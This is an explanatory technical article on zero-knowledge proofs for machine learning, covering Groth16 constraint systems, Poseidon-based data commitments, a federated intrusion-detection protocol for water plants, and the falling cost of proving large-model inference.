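# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training: what can be proved, what it costs, and why checks in federated learning stop at the model update

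## How a computation becomes a proof

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Its best-known use today is in privacy-preserving cryptocurrencies such as Zcash, where a proof shows that a hidden payment obeys the rules. In machine learning, a firm could use such a proof to show a regulator or customer that it trained a neural network with a declared procedure on a declared dataset, without revealing the data or the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

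The public part of such a claim is called the statement. The private values that make it true, including the data, the weights and every intermediate result, are called the witness. Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (2016) gives the three properties a proof system needs. Completeness means a prover with a valid witness can convince the verifier. Soundness means a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the witness.

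In the systems discussed here, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers therefore call them arguments and reserve "proof" for the stronger guarantee, though in practice nearly everyone says "proof" for both. These systems also need a stricter property, knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who produces a valid proof must hold a witness. When a dataset is hidden and only its short fingerprint is public, the proof has to show that the prover has a matching dataset, because there are endlessly many possible datasets and almost any fingerprint matches one of them.

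A zk-SNARK is also succinct, meaning that its proof is short and quick to check however long the computation ran. Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate features. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that the cryptocurrency industry often labels proofs "ZK" when they are only succinct. Someone who buys a "ZK proof" to protect private weights should check that it hides them.

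### From three lines of code to two equations

Proof systems do not take programs as input. They take equations, and somebody has to translate. Consider a program that measures how badly a one-weight model predicts a target:

```
p = w * x
e = p - t
L = e * e
```

With weight w = 3, input x = 4 and target t = 14, the prediction p is 12, the error e is −2 and the loss L is 4. In this example, L is public and everything else is private.

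The most common target format is the rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS. Each constraint in it has the form (linear combination) × (linear combination) = (linear combination), where the combinations run over the witness, the public values and the constant 1. The toy program needs two constraints:

w · x = p

(p − t) · (p − t) = L

Three lines became two equations because the subtraction fits inside the brackets. Additions, subtractions and multiplications by known constants don't need their own constraints, so only products of two unknown values add to the count. Researchers in this field therefore usually measure a computation's size by its number of constraints.

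The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, meaning the whole numbers from 0 up to but not including a large prime, with every result reduced modulo that prime. If the prime were 101, the error −2 would become 99, and 99 × 99 = 9,801 would leave a remainder of 4 after division by 101, which matches (−2)² = 4. Real systems use primes of about 254 bits.

The two equations alone prove very little. A prover who can choose w, x and t freely can reach a loss of 4 with w = 1, x = 1 and t = −1, without training or measuring anything. The private values have to be tied to something outside the proof, using commitments.

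### Groth16, step by step

Groth's 2016 construction, known as Groth16, takes R1CS as input and produces a proof of three group elements. Its central idea is to combine all the constraints into one polynomial equation.

The first toy constraint corresponds to the point X = 1 and the second to X = 2. The left-hand factors are 3 and −2, and the line through them is U(X) = 8 − 5X. The right-hand factors, 4 and −2, give V(X) = 10 − 6X, and the results, 12 and 4, give W(X) = 20 − 8X. Then U·V − W = 30X² − 90X + 60 = 30 · (X − 1)(X − 2). In general, U·V − W is a multiple of (X − 1)(X − 2) if and only if both constraints hold. If the prover had claimed a loss of 5, U·V − W would be −1 at X = 2, and no such quotient would exist. With n constraints, the lines become polynomials of degree below n, and the condition becomes U·V = W + h·Z, where Z vanishes at all n points and h is the quotient (30 in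 the toy case).

Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so testing the equation at one random point s is enough, provided the prover does not know s. Groth16 does this in three stages.

In the setup, someone picks s and four other secret numbers at random and publishes only elliptic-curve group elements computed from them, from which nobody can feasibly recover the numbers. These elements form the proving key, and a small part of them forms the verification key. The key depends on the circuit's constraints, so changing one coefficient of the program means running the setup again. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers can forge proofs of false statements. To protect against this, many parties usually run the setup jointly, and only one of them needs to destroy their share.

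To create a proof, the prover computes the whole witness, derives h, and combines elements of the proving key into three group elements, A, B and C. Two of the secret numbers ensure that all three use the same witness. Fresh randomness in each proof makes it zero-knowledge.

To check the proof, the verifier needs to multiply disguised values. A pairing allows exactly one such multiplication, taking two disguised numbers and returning a disguise of their product. The check is a single equation, A·B = (a constant) + (a term for the public inputs) + C·(a constant). One of its four pairings can be computed in advance, which leaves three for the verifier to compute.

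The verifier checks the same equation on three elements however many constraints the circuit has, so checking time does not grow with the circuit. Only public inputs add work, at one group operation each.

Unlike the verifier's work, the prover's work grows with the circuit. According to Groth, proving a circuit with m variables and n constraints takes roughly m + 3n slow operations in one group and n in another, plus the polynomial arithmetic. The proving key holds about m + 2n elements of the first group and n of the second. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) doubled a circuit from 148,888 to 297,736 constraints on a laptop-class processor. Proving time rose from 6.55 to 12.0 seconds, and the proving key grew from 108.7 to 217.4 megabytes. Checking the proof took 300 milliseconds for the smaller circuit and 290 for the larger one.

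Groth proves security against attackers who use only the group's ordinary operations and exploit no special structure in the curve. This assumption is stronger than those most cryptography relies on, and Groth calls it an aggressive choice made for performance. Another common complaint is that each circuit needs its own setup. Newer systems such as PLONK reuse one setup for every circuit up to a given size, and others need no secret setup, usually with longer proofs or slower checking. Systems built for neural networks often rely on other techniques, including the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point, and lookup arguments, which prove that values appear in a fixed table.

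### Pinning down the data

A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change it later. The simplest kind is a published cryptographic hash of the data, with some random padding to prevent guessing. The proof then also shows that the private values in the witness hash to the published commitment. This requires running the hash function inside the constraint system, so the choice of hash matters a great deal.

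SHA-256, the standard hash function elsewhere, shifts individual bits, combines them with exclusive-or and adds 32-bit words with carries, which a processor does easily. In a field of 254-bit numbers, each bit needs its own variable, a constraint b · (1 − b) = 0 to force it to be 0 or 1, and further constraints for the logic. Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2021) designed Poseidon for use inside proofs, and it works directly on field elements. Its only nonlinear operation raises a value to the fifth power, which takes three constraints: one to square the value, one to square the result, and one to multiply by the original value. The version that compresses two values into one applies this operation 81 times, for a total of 243 constraints, since the other steps are linear and add none.

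Datasets call for a Merkle tree. Hash each record to form the leaves, hash the leaves in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and carry on until one value remains, the root. The root commits to every record at once. To show that a particular record belongs to the tree, the prover needs only that record and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up: 10 for a thousand records, 30 for a billion. Grassi and colleagues counted the constraints for a single such path in a tree of 2³⁰ leaves:

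| Hash function | Constraints for one path |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 826,020 |
| Pedersen hash (used in Zcash) | 41,400 |
| Poseidon, two-to-one | 7,290 |

Poseidon needs about 1/113 as many constraints as SHA-256. It is also much newer, and its designers had to fix an earlier version after other cryptographers found that some choices of its internal matrix were unsafe. They now take the smallest number of rounds that resists every attack they know of and add a margin.

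### Real numbers in a field of integers

Neural networks and sensors use fractions and negative numbers, which a finite field doesn't have. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each value by a power of two and rounds the result. Nijsse and colleagues scale by 2¹⁶, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. A negative value would wrap round to a huge number near the prime, so they also add 2³¹ to every scaled value. A flow reading of −62 then becomes 2,143,420,416. The circuit must check that each encoded value fits in 32 bits, because otherwise a prover could use a huge number that wraps round to give the result they want. The check splits the value into bits and takes 32 constraints.

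Multiplying two numbers scaled by 2¹⁶ gives a product scaled by 2³², and every further multiplication adds another 16 bits until the value overflows the field. The product therefore has to be scaled back down, but a finite field has no rounding operation. Instead, the prover supplies the quotient and remainder as extra witness values, and the circuit checks that they recombine to the product and, again bit by bit, that the remainder is small. A single real-number multiplication can require one constraint for the product and dozens for the rounding. A sum of many products can be rounded just once, which helps because neural networks consist largely of such sums.

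### Training, alone and in a federation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Mini-batch gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step draws a small group of examples (a mini-batch, often of a hundred or so) and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that the learning rate controls. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times, each time starting from the weights the previous step produced.

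Backpropagation computes the gradient. The forward pass runs the examples through the network layer by layer and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule at each layer, from last to first. A training step consists of one forward pass, one backward pass and one weight update on one mini-batch. In the toy model, the gradient is 2 · e · x = 2 · (−2) · 4 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 3 to 3.16, the prediction moves from 12 to 12.64, and the loss falls from 4 to about 1.85. A proof of this step needs one constraint for the forward product and one for the backward product, plus constraints for the rounding.

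Federated learning spreads training over several organisations that will not pool their data. In each round, a central server, the aggregator, sends the current weights to all participants, the clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns only the model update, which is the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The aggregator then combines the updates, in the simplest scheme by a weighted average. Because the data stays private, the aggregator cannot see what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) describes a design that uses Groth16 to guard against this. It assumes that attackers may submit a poisoned model, forge a proof, or supply wrong proof parameters so that an honest client fails its check.

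### What a proof of training asserts

Sanjam Garg and colleagues define a zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). A party proves that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and reveals nothing more about either.

- The public statement holds a commitment to the dataset D, a commitment to the starting weights θ₀, a commitment to the final weights θ_T, and a full description of the training algorithm: the network's architecture, the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps T and the rule for choosing mini-batches.
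- The witness holds D, θ₀, θ_T, the random padding of the commitments, and all the values that arise in between.
- The relation holds when the three commitments open to D, θ₀ and θ_T, and running the algorithm on D from θ₀ gives exactly θ_T.

The relation needs a training algorithm with a single right answer, rounding included, but ordinary training on graphics processors uses floating-point numbers and can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The rule must also determine any random choices. If the prover can choose the order of the mini-batches, for example, it can try many orders and prove only the one it likes, so the rule has to derive the order from a seed outside the prover's control.

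The relation also does not constrain where D came from, so a client that invents its sensor readings, commits to them and trains on them faithfully has a valid witness.

### The claim under examination

In work published in September 2026, Nijsse and colleagues built a federated system in which water plants jointly train an intrusion detector, and each plant proves a fact about its data instead of proving its training. They made that choice because, they argue, proving training from end to end "remains computationally prohibitive", as backpropagation and gradient descent generate "billions of arithmetic constraints per iteration". They say Groth16 combined with hashes such as Poseidon has shown practical efficiency for inference (running a finished model on an input) and for commitments to sensor telemetry. According to them, available schemes therefore "verify operations on model updates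 or server-side arithmetic", and none checks whether a client's data are physically valid.

The argument depends mainly on its middle step, which is also the least specific. Nijsse and colleagues rely on two surveys for the figure of billions and don't tie it to a particular network or batch size, although the count depends heavily on both. *ByzSFL* (2025), another scheme for federated learning, supports the last step by describing earlier zero-knowledge work in the field as limited to small, simple statements such as range and bound checks.

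However, at least one scheme for proving local training existed before 2026. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023) describes a circuit whose inputs are a client's training data and model parameters and whose outputs include the optimised parameters. It splits local training into pieces, proves each with a modified Groth16, and adds a proof that each piece's output is the next piece's input. "Consequently" can therefore only be right as a judgement about how large a model such a proof can cover before the number of constraints becomes impractical.

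## Proving a check on committed sensor data

Nijsse and colleagues built PA-FL Lite, a protocol in which each water plant proves that a batch of its sensor readings obeys the plant's physics. It is a good first case because its circuit uses only a few kinds of simple arithmetic.

### The rules and the protocol

The plant is SWaT, a small working water-purification plant that researchers in Singapore use for security experiments. It has 51 sensors and actuators, and Nijsse and colleagues keep one row of readings every five seconds. From a recording with no attacks they extract nine rules. Six link a pump or valve to a flow meter, which should read about its usual value while the pump runs steadily and about zero while the pump is off. The other three are mass balances, in which the change in a tank's level since the previous row should equal a weighted sum of the metered flows plus a constant.

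In one attack on the testbed, the attacker lowered a tank's reported level by 1 mm per second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. The balance predicts a rise, but the logged level drops by 5 mm per row, which breaks the rule. Each rule tolerates errors up to 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of its error on clean data. About four in a thousand untampered rows still break a rule.

A round runs like this:

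1. The plant hashes each of the 1,024 rows in its batch (about 85 minutes of readings), builds a Merkle tree over them with Poseidon, and sends the 32-byte root.
2. Once every plant has sent a root, the aggregator broadcasts a random number, from which both sides derive the same 32 row positions.
3. The plant sends a Groth16 proof that these rows belong to the tree with that root and contain at most one violation.
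4. The aggregator checks the proof. If it fails, the plant's update stays out of that round.

The plant has to send the root before the random number arrives, so that it gets only one try per round. A batch that is 23% bad would pass about one draw in 460. If the 32 positions depended only on the root, the plant could keep changing an irrelevant digit and rehashing until it got a passing draw, before sending anything.

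### Four choices in the circuit

**Rule coefficients are constants.** If the coefficients and tolerances were private inputs, a plant could set every coefficient to zero and any data would pass. Public inputs would also prevent this, but each product of a coefficient and a reading would then need its own constraint, because both would be variables. With constants, the whole rule is a linear combination and needs no constraints until the comparison at the end. This saves little, because even if all nine rules used every relevant reading, the products would add only 324 constraints to the 9,304 that each sampled row needs. Using constants also means that changing the rules, for example after a pump replacement, requires a new Groth16 setup. The aggregator can also read the coefficients from the circuit, which reveals something about the plant's layout.

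Adding 2³¹ to every scaled reading keeps negative values from wrapping around in the field. Negative values occur because an attacker who adjusts data to satisfy the rules can push a flow meter's reading below zero. Without the offset, the range check would reject any batch containing a negative value, even if the batch satisfied the rules. Because the rules are linear, the offset shifts each rule's error by a known amount, which the circuit can subtract. The error stays below 2⁵³, far below the prime, so the field arithmetic agrees with ordinary signed arithmetic. Each reading is also multiplied by a coefficient only once, so the circuit can compare the result with a tolerance at the same scale and skip the compute-intensive rounding. Nijsse and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this fixed-point check is equivalent to the floating-point one.

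A Poseidon call takes at most 16 inputs, and the nine rules use 18 channels. The circuit hashes these 18 in two chunks, then combines the results with a hash of the row's other channels, which the plant computes beforehand. The root therefore still commits to the whole row. The main reason for this design is that it takes fewer constraints, 1,095 per row against about 1,500 with one wide hash.

In PA-FL Lite, each check outputs 0 or 1 to record whether a sampled row violates a rule, and the circuit allows at most one violation in total. If it required every rule to hold on every sampled row, a single violation would make a proof impossible, and an honest batch with 0.39% bad rows would fail about 12% of the time. The pump rules do not apply while a pump is switching, so the circuit skips those checks, and a second counter limits the number skipped to eight. Without that limit, a plant could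 avoid the pump rules by reporting pumps that switch constantly.

The budget is slightly stricter than allowing one bad row, because the counter adds up failed checks and a single row that breaks two rules exceeds it. In one test, 32 rows from a batch with 21% bad rows produced 18 violations, though 32 such rows would typically include only about seven bad ones.

### Where the constraints go

A mass balance compares a row with the one before it, so each sampled position requires the plant to open two rows.

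| Part of the circuit | Constraints per sampled row | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two Merkle paths | 4,840 | 52% |
| Two row hashes | 2,190 | 24% |
| Range checks on 36 readings | 1,152 | 12% |
| Nine tolerance checks | 1,035 | 11% |
| Skipped-check flags and position bits | 87 | 1% |
| Total | 9,304 | |

Checking 32 samples takes 297,736 constraints, including a few shared ones. The physical rules account for about an eighth of the total, and hashing and Merkle paths account for 76%.

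These counts agree with an independent measurement. A path through a tree of 1,024 leaves has ten levels, so PA-FL Lite uses 242 constraints per level. *Performance Evaluation of zk-SNARK Protocols for Privacy-Preserving Sensor Data Verification* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2026) reports 240 constraints for one Poseidon hash and 3,890 for a 16-level path, or 243 per level.

The design depends heavily on Poseidon. Grassi and colleagues counted roughly 27,500 constraints per SHA-256 hash. At that rate, the Merkle paths alone would need 17.6 million constraints, 59 times the size of the whole circuit. Poseidon's security therefore matters. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which had funded years of work on Poseidon, dropped it from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favour of conventional hashes. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026),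 nobody had published a practical break of the full version with recommended settings. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) describes a new family of attacks and likewise says that earlier attacks on shortened versions did not break the recommended settings.

### Time, memory, and the cost of checking every row

On an Apple M3 Pro, a laptop processor, generating the proof takes 12.0 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory. Checking it takes 290 milliseconds. The proof is 806 bytes as JSON text, or 256 in binary. Together with the root, it adds about 0.2% to the size of a model update.

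Proving takes 12 seconds, which is short compared with the 85 minutes of readings but long compared with the training. Nijsse and colleagues simulate a whole federation of ten plants over 25 rounds in 17 seconds on the same machine. Proving would take each plant 300 seconds over those rounds.

Kuznetsov and colleagues provide a second set of timings, for Groth16 only. They ran eight circuits 20 times each, using the same software as PA-FL Lite but on a Windows desktop. Proofs averaged 805 bytes and took an average of 0.66 seconds to check, whether the circuit had one constraint or 1.5 million. For the largest circuit, which verifies a standard digital signature, computing the witness took 223 seconds and generating the proof took another 47.9 seconds.

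They also report that proving time grows only with about the fourth root of circuit size, which is an artefact of start-up time. A circuit with a single constraint takes 0.71 seconds to prove, and the proving times of the seven smaller circuits differ by at most 0.2 seconds. The fitted curve predicts about 11 seconds for their largest circuit, less than a quarter of the measured time. The speed on that circuit, 31,500 constraints per second, is a better guide. Comparing the two sizes of PA-FL Lite, which removes the fixed overhead, gives a similar rate of about 27,300 per second.

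What would it cost to check all 1,024 rows? Simply repeating the current circuit would take 9.5 million constraints, nearly six minutes and more than 90 GB of memory. But a circuit that reads every row doesn't need Merkle paths, because it can rebuild the whole tree, and it needs to hash and range-check each row only once:

- 1,024 row hashes: 1.12 million constraints
- 1,023 hashes to build the tree: 0.25 million
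- range checks: 0.59 million
- tolerance checks and flags: 1.15 million

That makes about 3.1 million, roughly ten times the current circuit. If time and memory keep growing in proportion, the proof would take just under two minutes and about 30 GB, which barely fits on the 36 GB machine that Nijsse and colleagues used. On these figures, sampling is only worthwhile up to about 330 rows, beyond which checking them all takes less work.

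Memory is the tighter limit, and newer provers may need less of it. *Sluice* (Lee, Kim and Oh, 2026) describes a Groth16 prover that streams its data from storage, so its working memory grows with the logarithm of the circuit size. The proof and the verifier stay the same.

### How often a bad batch gets through

If a share p of the rows is bad, a sample of 32 passes when it contains no bad row or exactly one:

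P(pass) = (1 − p)³² + 32 · p · (1 − p)³¹

Nijsse and colleagues tested a batch with spliced-in recordings of real attacks, in which 23.34% of the rows break a rule. The formula gives a pass probability of 0.0002 + 0.0020, or about 0.2%. Their simulation of 19,992 random draws matches this, with a detection rate of 99.8%. With 16 sampled rows, the formula and the simulation both give a detection rate of 91.7%.

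| Bad rows in the batch | Share | Caught with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a typical honest batch) | 0.39% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.68% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% |
| 51 | 5% | 48% |
| 102 | 10% | 84% |
| 239 | 23.34% | 99.8% |

The formula slightly understates detection when rows break several rules at once, because the circuit counts each failure. For a batch in which the pump records are shifted by five minutes relative to the flows, the formula predicts a detection rate of 99.5%, and the simulation gives 99.8%.

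The batch with seven bad rows comes from an attacker who knows the rules and adjusts the poisoned readings just enough to satisfy them. It passes about 98% of the time. Checking every row would not help, because the admission rule accepts any batch with up to 1% bad rows, which is ten rows out of 1,024. The batch with 5% bad rows is five times over that limit, but it still passes about half the time because the check covers only a sample of rows.

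Catching the 5% batch 99% of the time would take about 130 sampled rows. With the budget still at one, about 9% of honest batches would then fail, so the budget would have to rise too. Even at 32 rows, the simulation rejects 1.5% of honest batches, twice the rate the formula predicts for a typical batch, probably because violations cluster in certain stretches of the recording and some rows break more than one rule. If rounds are independent, an honest plant has about a 31% chance of having a batch rejected in at least one of 25 rounds. The proof system reports only valid or invalid, but the plant can rerun the rules on its own data to find out why a batch failed.

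All of these rates assume that nobody can forge a proof, and that assumption weakened in December 2026. PA-FL Lite uses the elliptic curve BN254, which its software calls BN128. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that this curve is vulnerable to attack by existing computers, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, told users to assume that well-resourced adversaries can mount practical attacks. The attack remains secret, so outsiders cannot estimate the resources it requires.

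With Groth16, anyone who can work back from the published proving key to the setup's secret numbers can forge a proof of any claim, including that an invented batch is clean. The plant's readings are safer, since Groth16's zero-knowledge property does not depend on the curve being hard to break. Switching to another pairing curve may not be enough. In a post he labelled speculation, quoted in The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), Drake put the main alternative, BLS12-381, in the same more exposed group. A real deployment would do better with a proof system that avoids elliptic curves, though it would probably have to accept larger proofs.

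### Why this statement is cheap

The circuit reads fewer than 2,000 private values. It needs so few because the claim is about the share of bad rows, and a few random rows give decent evidence of that share. The circuit also leaves out training, so even with a valid proof, a plant could commit honest rows and send an update that it trained on other data.

The arithmetic is also easy to prove, because every coefficient in the rules is a known constant. In training, the weights are private and change at every step, so each product of a weight and an input needs its own constraint. Each rule is one weighted sum followed by one comparison, whereas a network feeds the result of each layer into the next and has to keep rounding.

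A plant proves the statement once per round, and each round's proof is independent of the others. A proof of a whole training run also has to show that each step follows from the previous one.

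## Proving one run of a trained model

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and running it on one input takes a single forward pass, which alternates layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. A proof of that run can show a customer that an output came from a particular model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that without such a proof, a hosting service could secretly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises.

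### Compiling the weights into the circuit

PA-FL Lite's rules take almost no computation to evaluate because their coefficients are constants, and the same approach works for a trained network. *Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that writes every weight into an R1CS circuit as a constant and proves the circuit with Groth16. It suits identity checks, where a phone proves that a published network accepted its owner's photo without revealing the photo.

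Linear layers need no constraints when the weights are constant, so the constraints come from the activation functions between them. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To determine a value's sign, the circuit splits the value into 254 bits, using one constraint per bit. It then multiplies the value by its sign bit, which brings the total to 255 constraints. The split also handles rounding, because dropping the lowest bits scales the number back down.

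The constraint counts that Zakharov and colleagues report for fully connected networks fit this rule closely:

| Weights | ReLUs | 255 × ReLUs | Constraints reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 100 | 25,500 | 29,000 |
| 2 million | 10 | 2,550 | 5,900 |
| 1 million | 2,100 | 535,500 | 543,000 |
| 2 million | 6,060 | 1,545,300 | 1,560,000 |

With private weights, the network with ten ReLUs would need about 2 million more constraints, over 300 times its current total.

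Zakharov and colleagues also say that proving time depends only on the number of activations, but their timings don't quite support this. The network with ten ReLUs takes 0.27 seconds to prove, while the one with a hundred takes 0.12 seconds. Linear layers add no constraints, but the prover still has to multiply through 2 million weights in field arithmetic to compute the witness.

Fixing the weights in the circuit makes them public, since anyone with the circuit can read them. A company that sells access to its model can't accept that. Each retrained model also needs its own Groth16 setup, just as a changed rule does in PA-FL Lite. That is tolerable for a model that changes once a year, but not for a federation that produces a new model every round. A verifier also has to check that the verification key belongs to the published model, for instance by recompiling the circuit. This method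 can't be used for training, because the weights keep changing.

### Private weights and the sumcheck protocol

A model's owner can keep the weights private by publishing a commitment to them once and proving each run against it. Every product of a weight and an input then multiplies two unknowns. In *zkVC*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count 12 constraints for multiplying a 3×2 matrix by a 2×2 one. Multiplying a 49×320 matrix by a 320×512 one, a size found in a small transformer, takes 8 million constraints, and they report proving times of up to about three minutes on a 16-core processor.

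Their remedy is to multiply each output by a different power of a random number and check the sum, instead of checking each output. Two errors could cancel in a plain sum, but they almost never do here because the prover learns the random number only after fixing the matrices. The 12 constraints become 2, and in general the number of constraints falls to the length of the shared dimension. Together with a second optimisation, this makes proving about 12 times faster.

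The sumcheck protocol takes the idea further and removes the matrix product from the circuit. Suppose A holds a layer's inputs, B its weights and C the claimed product:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50)

Checking C directly takes eight multiplications. With sumcheck, the prover first commits to A and B, and the two sides then proceed as follows.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = 2 for the rows and s = 3 for the columns. To mix two rows with r means to take (1 − r) times the first plus r times the second, so r = 0 gives the first row, r = 1 gives the second, and any other value gives a blend. Mixing C's rows with 2 gives (67, 78), and mixing those two entries with 3 gives 100.
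2. The prover mixes A's rows with 2, which gives (5, 6), and B's columns with 3, which gives (8, 10). If C is right, 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 must equal 100. The whole matrix product has become one sum of two terms.
3. The prover draws a line through each pair, 5 + X and 8 + 2X, and sends their product g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². The two terms of the sum are g(0) = 40 and g(1) = 60. The verifier checks that they add up to 100.
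4. The verifier picks a third random number, say t = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The prover must now show that the two lines take the values 9 and 16 there, since 9 · 16 = 144. Each value is a blend of all the entries of one matrix, and the prover opens the commitments at that single point.

Suppose the prover claims that C's last entry is 51. The verifier's mixture comes to 106, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 46 + 12X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. At X = 4 it gives 126, but the committed matrices give 144, so the check fails. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at X = 1. Real systems draw t from a field so large that t is very unlikely to be such a point.

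Larger matrices need one round for each binary digit of the shared index. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, and a plain circuit would need a constraint for each. Sumcheck takes ten rounds, with three numbers per round. The prover still multiplies the matrices in the ordinary way, and the extra work for the proof grows only with the number of entries. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing everything sent so far, so it doesn't have to wait for messages from a verifier.

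The value 9 in the example is a claim about this layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover can work backwards from the final answer to the original input, layer by layer. The matrix products in a backward pass have the same form, so sumcheck is useful for training too.

Sumcheck alone does not hide anything. The 16 that the prover revealed is a mixture of the private weights, and every further proof reveals another mixture. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates that about 19,000 proofs from his system, which has no masking, would reveal all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model. To prevent this leak, zero-knowledge versions add random masks to the messages and commitments.

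### Lookup tables for everything else

ReLU, softmax and normalisation are not sums of products. A lookup argument handles them by proving that each input and its output appear together in a table that the prover and verifier both know. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the table has 256 rows, each with an input and its correct output.

A widely used version, LogUp, turns this into a comparison of two sums of fractions. Take the table 0, 1, 2, 3 and the private values 2, 3, 2. The prover states how often each table entry occurs, and the claim becomes:

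1/(X+2) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+2) = 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+3)

At X = 1, both sides equal 11/12. If one of the values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(X+5), which no combination of table entries can match, so the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random X. X must be chosen after the prover has fixed the values, and standard Groth16 has no step for this. Bionetta uses a variant that commits to the looked-up values first, which adds one proof element and one pairing.

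With lookups, Bionetta's circuit splits each value into larger chunks and looks each one up in a table, instead of splitting it into 254 single bits. For MobileNetV2, an image classifier with about 125,000 activations in this configuration, this reduces the number of constraints from 31.8 million to 2.5 million, or about 20 per activation. Proving takes 15 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with an estimated eight minutes using plain Groth16. It takes 23 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro. Very small networks need more constraints with this method, because the table itself adds about 65,000.

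Zakharov and colleagues also ran older frameworks on the same network. The general-purpose tool ezkl took over four hours, a thousand times longer than Bionetta. Part of that gap is real, but they had to run ezkl on a different server because it needed so much memory, and ezkl can also keep weights private, which Bionetta can't. The images were only 28×28 pixels. At the more usual 224×224, the same layers would apply about 64 times as many activations.

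Softmax takes more steps. It turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. In Solberg's system, the prover identifies the largest score and proves that no other exceeds it. The circuit subtracts each score from the largest to get differences of zero or more, and looks up the matching exponentials in a table. It then adds the exponentials and uses another table for the division. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate the exponential with repeated squaring, and set it to zero below a cut-off.

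Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by its typical size, which requires computing one over a square root. Solberg's circuit adds up the squares and multiplies the total by a power of two so that it lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. It then looks up the inverse square root of the scaled total and undoes the scaling. The exponent has to be even so that the square root of the scaling factor is also a power of two.

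Proving a run of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 108 billion lookups. LogUp counts occurrences within Solberg's field, which has only about 2.1 billion elements, so a false value repeated exactly as many times as the field has elements would count as zero occurrences and pass the check. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 batches, each smaller than the field.

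### How far the cost has fallen

In 2024, Bing-Jyue Chen and colleagues published ZKML, a compiler that translates models into general-purpose circuits and took about an hour to prove a run of the 2019 language model GPT-2. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM the same year. It uses sumcheck for matrix products and lookups for the rest, and it proved models a hundred times larger in less time. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues published zkGPT, which has tighter constraints for the nonlinear functions. The two newest systems, both from 2026, are Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, which Anthropic published.

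| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights | processor | about 1 hour | yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | GPU | under 15 minutes | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | processor | about 22 seconds | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | one H100 GPU | 58.8 seconds | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds | no |

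The proofs in the last two rows cover different things. Sable's proof covers a whole 4,096-token sequence, including how the model chose each token of its reply and why it stopped. FlashProve's 58.8 seconds is for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. That figure comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper that happens to share the model's name. In batches of 24, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per prompt. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token.

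Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, focused instead on supporting many kinds of model. Their compiler breaks a model into small standard operations, proves each with a protocol made for it, and folds the proofs into one. It supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in a standard industry benchmark for smaller devices, and proves up to six times faster than a general-purpose framework.

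The overhead of proving a run, compared with only running the model, has fallen sharply. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, cite benchmarks in which proving takes at least 10,000 times as long as inference. Solberg's Qwen2.5 proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, or about 90 times as long as a well-tuned standard server. At rental prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents. Sumcheck and lookups contributed to the gain, but much of it comes from small fields whose elements fit in one machine word, and from GPU code written for them.

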